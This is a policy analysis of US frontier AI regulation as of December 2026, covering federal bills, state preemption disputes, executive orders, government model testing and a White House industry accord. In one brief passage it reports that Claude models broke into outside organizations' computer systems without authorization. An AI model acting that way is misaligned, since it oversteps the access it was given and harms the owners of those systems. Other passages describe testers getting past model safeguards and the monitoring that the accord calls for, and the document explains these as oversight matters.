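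If the company's own plan ruled out releasing a model with this weakness, releasing it would still break the law and could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. A vaguer plan that met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements might allow the release.

If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. If it saw a serious but less urgent weakness, it would recommend a fix in its next report. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. The bill penalizes a company for failing to answer, but has no separate penalty for leaving the weakness unfixed.

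Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would have tested a company's model before the company's own engineers could use it. If the federal standards required stronger protection against biological misuse, the company would have had to improve its safeguards before using or selling the model. It would also have remained liable if the model later harmed someone through an unintended action.

For the same model, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would produce a government report, FRONTIER would mostly require the company to follow its own plan, and SAFE would let officials decide whether the plan was good enough.

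### Objections and replies

Industry groups object to the cost and to the exposure of secrets. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the "aggressive auditing regime" in FRONTIER's parent draft could put trade secrets at risk. FRONTIER addresses much of both objections. Companies could redact secrets from published reports, require auditors to read documents on site, and limit the notes they take. Only developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI would need a verifier, whose fees would be small compared with that spending.

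The penalties may be too low. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. According to Biometric Update, the Hawley–Blumenthal fine would deter even the largest companies, but a company that expected a new model to earn several times the fine might choose to pay it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill at least sets $1 million as the minimum, while FRONTIER caps the fine for each ordinary violation at that amount.

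Regulatory capture is a more serious problem. Under FRONTIER, the largest developers would choose and pay the verifiers that judge them, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. The sponsors tried to counter this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and having the Government Accountability Office report on the market each year. Verifiers could also lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. But the bill would shield them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one strong reason to be careful.

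Critics saw another sign of capture in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said these were sensible policies that it had promoted openly since June.

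Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. FRONTIER uses the same casualty and damage figures and also limits who in the government can act, so the figures do not support the comparison. The bills differ more clearly in their treatment of evaluators. FRONTIER would have the Commerce Department examine a verifier's methods before licensing it, while Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the department.

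Government testing does not rely on fees from developers, but it needs an agency that can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of a plan from OpenAI that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI's $10 million ceiling for 2026 would be a small budget for keeping evaluators inside every frontier company. But the institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators from nothing.

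Private verifiers would not remove the problem, because officials would still need enough expertise to license them and judge their methods. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for giving most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce without setting up an office or authorizing a budget. The bill first mentions the under secretary in a list of definitions. Its fees on developers would cover only the cost of the register.

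Opponents also argue that rules would help China. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump wrote that China's president had promised not to obstruct AI. This argument is stronger against some bills than others. Publishing a safety plan takes little time away from research, and a FRONTIER emergency order would stop one model for a few months at most unless the secretary renewed it. SAFE's limits on the growth of AI abilities could slow American companies much more. Supporters of such limits would need either a similar commitment from China or a convincing case that the danger justified losing some of the American lead.

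A final objection is that the rules would take effect too late. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. FRONTIER has a similar delay. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have to hire one within a year of the first license. If the department used all its time, that duty would begin about 18 months after enactment, or later if no verifier qualified at once.

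Some delay is unavoidable because officials need time to write standards and hire people who can apply them. Both bills partly compensate for the delay by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers at or soon after enactment. But a secretary with no evaluators might not learn of a danger until the company chose to report it. The Hawley–Blumenthal program, with its 90-day start, would provide information about dangers sooner than either bill.

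### Where the proposals stand

As of 4 December 2026:

- S. 5616, the bill that grew from the Romney framework, lapsed on 3 January 2025.
- S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, has been pending since 29 September 2025.
- Mark Warner's bill on testing frontier models before release dates from 21 July 2026.
- H.R. 9925, the original FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July 2026, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Trahan's revised version has no formal backing from Obernolte.
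- The AI Kill Switch Act also dates from 23 July 2026.
- The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill remains a matter of negotiation, with no published text when Reuters reported its terms.
- Sanders presented his ban on superintelligence on 23 September 2026.
- The MONITOR Act is a day old and has no Republican sponsor.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and its sponsors are still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments.

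In mid-September, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no bill to advance.

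## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws because the Constitution puts valid federal law above them. Most large AI companies wanted Congress to use that power so that they would have one set of rules. But states were already legislating, with about 100 AI measures in 38 states by July 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Reason (2025).

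This made it hard to assemble enough votes for any federal AI law. Most Democrats would not support a bill that overrode state laws, nor would Republicans who wanted to protect their states' powers or child-safety laws. But if a bill left state laws in place, companies would have to obey the federal law as well as the state ones, so much of the industry and many other Republicans would not support it. Either kind of opposition was enough to keep sponsors from the 60 votes they needed in the Senate. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

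### The state laws on frontier models

Three states regulate frontier developers directly, and all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The details below come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
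- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.
- Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline and requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

None of these laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model. They are also hard to enforce well. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and the legislature gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits.

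### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

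The moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes such a moratorium, which only suspends the states' authority temporarily, from ordinary preemption, in which federal law replaces state law. The House passed the full bill, including the moratorium, 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

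Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, without a cloture vote, under a process called reconciliation. However, each provision must have a real effect on the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws has little or none. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Under his first version, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states about $42 billion to extend high-speed internet.

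Cruz later tied the condition to a new $500 million fund, but Maria Cantwell argued that his wording still put the original $42 billion at risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) compared the House's direct ban with the Senate's financial pressure and found that both threatened state laws well beyond frontier safety, including those on consumer protection, children's safety online and government use of AI.

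Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to the moratorium because her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut it to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any law that requires a company to change its product burdens that product, so companies could have challenged the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

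She withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to do so. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for deletion once he was sure to lose, as did others who had backed the moratorium. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections, such as a children's online safety law, so she had not rejected preemption in principle. She has since drafted a national AI framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The vote shows that a moratorium without federal rules to replace state laws could not keep even the Republican majority's support, but it does not show how senators would have voted on a federal standard.

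### The attempt to use the defense bill

In a social media post in November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and asked Republicans to put preemption in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. The defense bill was certain to get a vote, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, whereas reconciliation required only a simple majority.

The super PAC Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign in support of overriding state AI laws. Nathan Leamer, who ran its advocacy arm, said the group would accept preemption without any new federal protections specific to AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. He thought existing laws, such as those against fraud, could deal with harms.

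State officials from both parties objected, as they had in the summer. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said overriding state laws without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Some Republicans proposed letting states keep laws against fraud and laws protecting children. The proposal did not produce a deal, and party leaders left preemption out of the final bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

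The Institute for Law & AI had expected this, mainly because Republicans needed Democratic votes and the many interest groups might not find a deal they could all accept.

### Trump's order of 11 December 2025

Days later, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. He had three complaints about their laws: 50 sets of rules were hard to follow, especially for start-ups; some laws forced "ideological bias" into models; and some regulated business outside the state's borders. His example of bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal officials these tasks:

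- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that made models alter truthful answers or made companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- The Commerce Department would deny states on that list BEAD money left over after they had paid for building networks. Other agencies would look for grants to which they could attach similar conditions.
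- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, and states' own use of AI.

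The passage on forced disclosure was the most relevant to frontier safety, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure requirements.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said only Congress can preempt state laws. That is nearly right, though a federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

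This limit weakens most of the order's tools. Congress has never expressly given the FCC power over AI models, and an FTC policy statement does not bind courts. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only where a statute lets them, and Trump accepted this by telling the Commerce Department to act "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The task force would struggle to persuade a court that states may not regulate beyond their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

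The order still had some effect. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. Colorado has since replaced that law with one that is easier on business, but its legislators had already postponed the original in August 2025 and were debating changes before Trump issued the order.

States kept passing laws on frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Illinois had also enacted its law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The threat of losing money may have discouraged other states from legislating, but bills that legislators decide not to introduce leave little evidence.

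### The March framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists seven priorities in them, including protecting children, supporting creators, preventing censorship and preempting "cumbersome" state laws. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration wanted Congress to override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome" national standard, while preserving some state authority. The phrase "undue burdens" recalled the failed Blackburn–Cruz compromise and had the same weakness, because states and companies would disagree about which burdens were undue.

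Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. They published a draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Obernolte accepted federal duties for frontier developers and $100 million a year for CAISI, while Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happened after a model's release, and their general laws would still apply.

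The draft's key term was "development," which it defined to include choosing what to train a model for, training it, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Many state laws do not separate these steps from a model's later use. For example, a state might require companies to keep their chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, and a company might be able to comply only by retraining its model.

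Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He relied on a 2012 case about California's ban on slaughterhouses selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Congress had already barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as such a rule. California won the 2023 case largely because Congress had not expressly preempted the state law at issue. An Act of Congress would therefore threaten state AI laws far more than Trump's order did.

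In July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the bill would regulate transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in those areas. The summary refers to "new" duties but also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so the sponsors evidently meant it to cover existing laws too.

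The table shows how the three texts would apply to some state laws. The June column follows Bullock's analysis, and the other two columns are based on the wording of the proposals.

| State law | House moratorium, May 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked where they overlap with the federal duties |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce sexual images of children | Probably blocked | Almost certainly blocked | Kept |
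| Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked | Probably kept |
| Idaho's child-safety law for chatbots | Blocked | Uncertain | Kept |
| A fraud law that applies to everyone | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### The arguments for and against one national rule

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state laws. He says experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of state laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said such a patchwork would also slow the United States in its race with China.

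Another argument for overriding state laws is democratic. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so California's legislature can in effect set rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California elections.

The cost argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier models, because the three state laws have much in common. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The laws also apply to few start-ups, since few can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The argument is stronger for small companies that sell hiring or lending software in many states, where the rules vary more.

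Bullock gives a better reason for federal action. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complex rules, and it could set minimum standards for safety plans and license the people who check them. State agencies would struggle to do this for companies based elsewhere. But Congress could pass a federal law for this purpose without overriding the state ones.

Opponents of broad preemption include civil rights groups, child-safety advocates, most Democrats and many Republican state officials. The Center for American Progress accepts preemption in narrow cases but prefers the Clean Air Act's model, in which federal standards set a minimum and states may go further. Companies reply that this would add a federal law to the patchwork of state laws they already face.

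Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet written. Legislators meant SB 53 and its successors as a first step, and states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. A three-year ban starting in 2026 would have blocked stronger state laws on AI development until 2029, while he expected the models to become both more capable and more dangerous. If Congress failed to update its own law in that time, the country would still have only the safeguards of 2026.

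He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. The July bill came close to that, but it did not address his worry about future laws, because states could not have strengthened their rules in those three areas even if the federal ones proved too weak.

### The bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, the three leading frontier AI bills would all leave stronger state laws in force: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. This was a reversal for Trahan, who had accepted preemption in June and July to win Republican support. Roll Call reported that the idea had already brought her significant criticism.

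The midterm elections probably made the change easier. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, as Smith notes, so they will no longer need a Republican Speaker to schedule a vote. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and the signature of a president who has asked for preemption since November 2025.

Republicans and companies have not dropped the demand, which was part of both the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft and Anthropic's proposal that autumn.

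## What presidents did without a new law

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both acted on frontier AI without waiting for Congress, and both relied mainly on promises that companies could break without a legal penalty. Biden also imposed one binding requirement, that developers report on the training and testing of their largest models. Trump ended it on his first day back in office. In 2026, Trump asked the leading developers for voluntary tests and audits.

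### Where the power came from

Biden based the reporting requirement for companies on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defense. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department used it to restrict exports of the most powerful closed models. Two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

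Presidents also decide how agencies use and buy technology, and the government spends more than $100 billion a year on computing. In March 2024, Biden's budget office told agencies to stop using AI that could affect people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards by December. In July 2025, Trump told them to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Companies had to meet these conditions to sell the affected products to the government.

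A voluntary agreement requires no statute, so a president can announce one as soon as the companies consent, though any company can later withdraw.

### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised that their own staff and outside experts would test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They would share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

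The promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but they set no deadlines and accepted no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish a company for deceiving the public, so a false claim to have tested a model might have been illegal, but simply doing less than promised would have been much harder to punish.

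*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero, so these figures measure openness better than safety, though they do show how little outsiders could verify.

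### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 tasks in it for over 50 federal bodies. Nearly all of them were instructions to officials. The main exception was a passage telling the Commerce Department to require reports from companies within 90 days. Developers had to disclose:

- any current or planned training of a model above the threshold, and how they protected the process from attackers
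- who held the finished model and how they guarded it against theft
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a specialized model can be powerful in biology with much less computing. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to train a model at the general threshold.

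Under the Defense Production Act, willfully refusing to report is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. But the order gave officials no power over what companies did after reporting, so a developer could report alarming test results and release the model the next day.

Republicans argued that Biden was stretching a law meant for wartime supply. The administration could reply that a model able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons matters to national defense, and that it was only collecting information. No court settled the question before the order ended.

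Officials met many of the order's early deadlines. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring companies to report. The budget office issued its rules for agencies 150 days after the order, and NIST published guidance on the risks of generative AI after 270 days. The permanent rules for companies moved more slowly. The Commerce Department did not propose a regular system of quarterly reports until September 2024, and expected it to cover no more than about 15 companies. When Biden left office, the department had not finished that rule or a second one that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers training large models.

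The general threshold was also too high to cover any publicly known model while the order was in force. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first model to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Before then, developers still had to report plans for models that large. The biological threshold had a more immediate effect, since ESM3, a protein model published in June 2024, had used about ten times that amount of computing.

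### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The administration placed it in NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that fall. They found that known methods got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. They published these findings four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The agreement gave the testers early access but no say over the release.

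### What Trump revoked and what survived

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other policies in a single order. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to undo whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. The reporting duty ended, and the Commerce Department never completed the proposed rule.

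Revoking the order did not by itself undo agencies' finished work, much of which continued. NIST's guidance stayed available, and the National Science Foundation continued its shared computing pilot for researchers. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies but kept the chief AI officers they had created, along with minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The surviving parts mostly helped researchers or set rules for officials, while companies lost their only binding duty under the order.

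The institute also survived, although Congress had failed to put it into law. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and accused the previous administration of using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and added a focus on foreign AI systems.

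CAISI then expanded the agreements it had inherited, signing new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards, or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its refusals.

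By November 2026, the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Congress has not specified in a statute whom the center answers to, so the administration can change that as easily as the name.

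### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The White House had abandoned an earlier version in May. The order calls for voluntary access to developers' frontier models up to 30 days before release and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

The details are in a separate framework that the administration has kept confidential. On 4 August, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials had no plans to publish it and would share it only with a select group of companies.

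Advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework in a letter of 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They welcomed the administration's work on safe AI but objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. Officials have good reasons to hide particular tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but not to hide the basic rules, such as which models the government reviews and what happens when testers find a serious danger.

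### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September, after a series of break-ins by AI models into outside computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

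Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
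2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same kind of check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes the problems.

This specified more precisely than the 2023 commitments who inside a company should be responsible for safety. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require private evaluators to warn the commerce secretary of urgent dangers.

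Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick with self-regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

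Two people close to the negotiations described the document differently. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

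On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), sets no safety duties. The new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the accord is not limited to AI that surpasses people, despite its name. In late November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission planned to make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (Bramwell, 2026). If it does so by regulation, companies could be legally required to use the term while their safety promises remain voluntary.

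### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). Fortune reported that the group would also consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

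The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It will also recommend how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better to security breaches. Under its charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture".

Clayton had already rejected a stronger idea from the industry. In September, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to evaluate new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton said no American should think that was a good strategy, and argued that the risk of not being first was high.

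On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and set the accord's first dates. The White House's statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses firmer language for some promises than for others:

| Date | What the companies promised | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | "agreed" |
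| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce internal controls | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee review compliance | "will aim to" |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so an auditor who started immediately might have little to audit against.

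The dates do make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By January, outsiders should be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and who the auditor is. They will learn much less about how good the audits are unless the companies publish the results.

### Has review become approval?

The table compares the legal force of the main measures.

| Measure | What a company must do by law | What officials can do if it refuses | Status in early December 2026 |
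|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | Nothing specific; it must not deceive the public | Investigate deception | No federal regulation has replaced them |
| Reports under Executive Order 14110 | Report on large models and computing clusters | Prosecute | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Testing agreements with the institute | Nothing unless it chooses to sign | Nothing under the agreements' voluntary terms | Continuing and expanded |
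| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Nothing under the order | In force |
| Accord of September 2026 | Nothing specific; it must not deceive the public | Investigate deception | First deadline is 31 December |

Formally, a company needs no federal approval to release a frontier model, but the Center for American Progress and Hashim et al. think current practice already comes close to licensing.

That view has a plausible basis. The task force's leaders include the head of an agency that investigates companies and a senior official at the Pentagon, a major buyer of technology. A developer that wants government contracts, export permission or the president's goodwill may treat their requests as instructions. Each company also has more reason to cooperate once its competitors have, because a company that refused would be the obvious suspect after an accident.

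But cooperating with a review is different from needing permission. If companies needed approval in practice, they would have to wait for a decision and hold back any model that officials rejected. The published terms require neither. The best evidence of such a system would be a case in which a company changed or delayed a release because officials objected, but the framework's confidentiality makes such cases hard for outsiders to identify. The public record so far supports saying that companies are expected to take part in reviews, but it doesn't establish that the reviews amount to licensing.

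If they have become a form of licensing, it serves both companies and the public poorly. A statute can require officials to give written reasons, decide by a deadline and defend a refusal in court. A company that yields to informal pressure gets none of these protections. The public can't rely on the arrangement either, because the next company might refuse or a president might stop asking.

### Did executive action relieve the pressure on Congress?

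Members of Congress could reasonably feel less urgency when the White House appeared to be dealing with a problem. Sacks's reaction to the accord shows how the accord's supporters could cite it to argue that no law was needed.

The timing gives little support to the theory that Executive Order 14110 held back legislation. When Biden signed the order, he said Congress still needed to act, and Chuck Schumer said that only legislation could provide a real answer. Members proposed more AI bills in 2024, while the order was in force, than in 2023. If the theory were right, revoking the order should have increased the pressure for a law, but Congress spent much of 2025 debating whether to stop the states from regulating AI. This test is imperfect because Republicans who opposed new AI rules took control of the Senate in the same month that Trump revoked the order.

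The accord came too late to explain the impasse of September 2026. Two weeks before the companies signed it, senators in both parties already expected no bill to advance. It also did not stop members from writing stricter proposals, such as the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, which both appeared afterward. The accord may have made Republican leaders less willing to schedule a vote, but nothing they have said publicly establishes that.

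A clearer effect of Biden's order was to make the subject more partisan. Ted Cruz opposed the bill to establish the AI Safety Institute because he saw it as an extension of Biden's policy. The bill might have met less resistance if the institute had not begun as a Biden project.

### Did it give Congress a model?

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations came into American policy through Executive Order 14110. Mitt Romney and his colleagues used it six months later, and the sponsors of later federal bills and three state laws then used it too. Nothing in the science of AI makes that exact number the point at which models become dangerous, so legislators most likely adopted it because companies and officials already knew it.

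The institute is the other clear example. Since 2024, members of both parties have tried to establish it in law, and the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a section on it. The institute's two years of testing models had shown that the government could do this work and that developers would cooperate.

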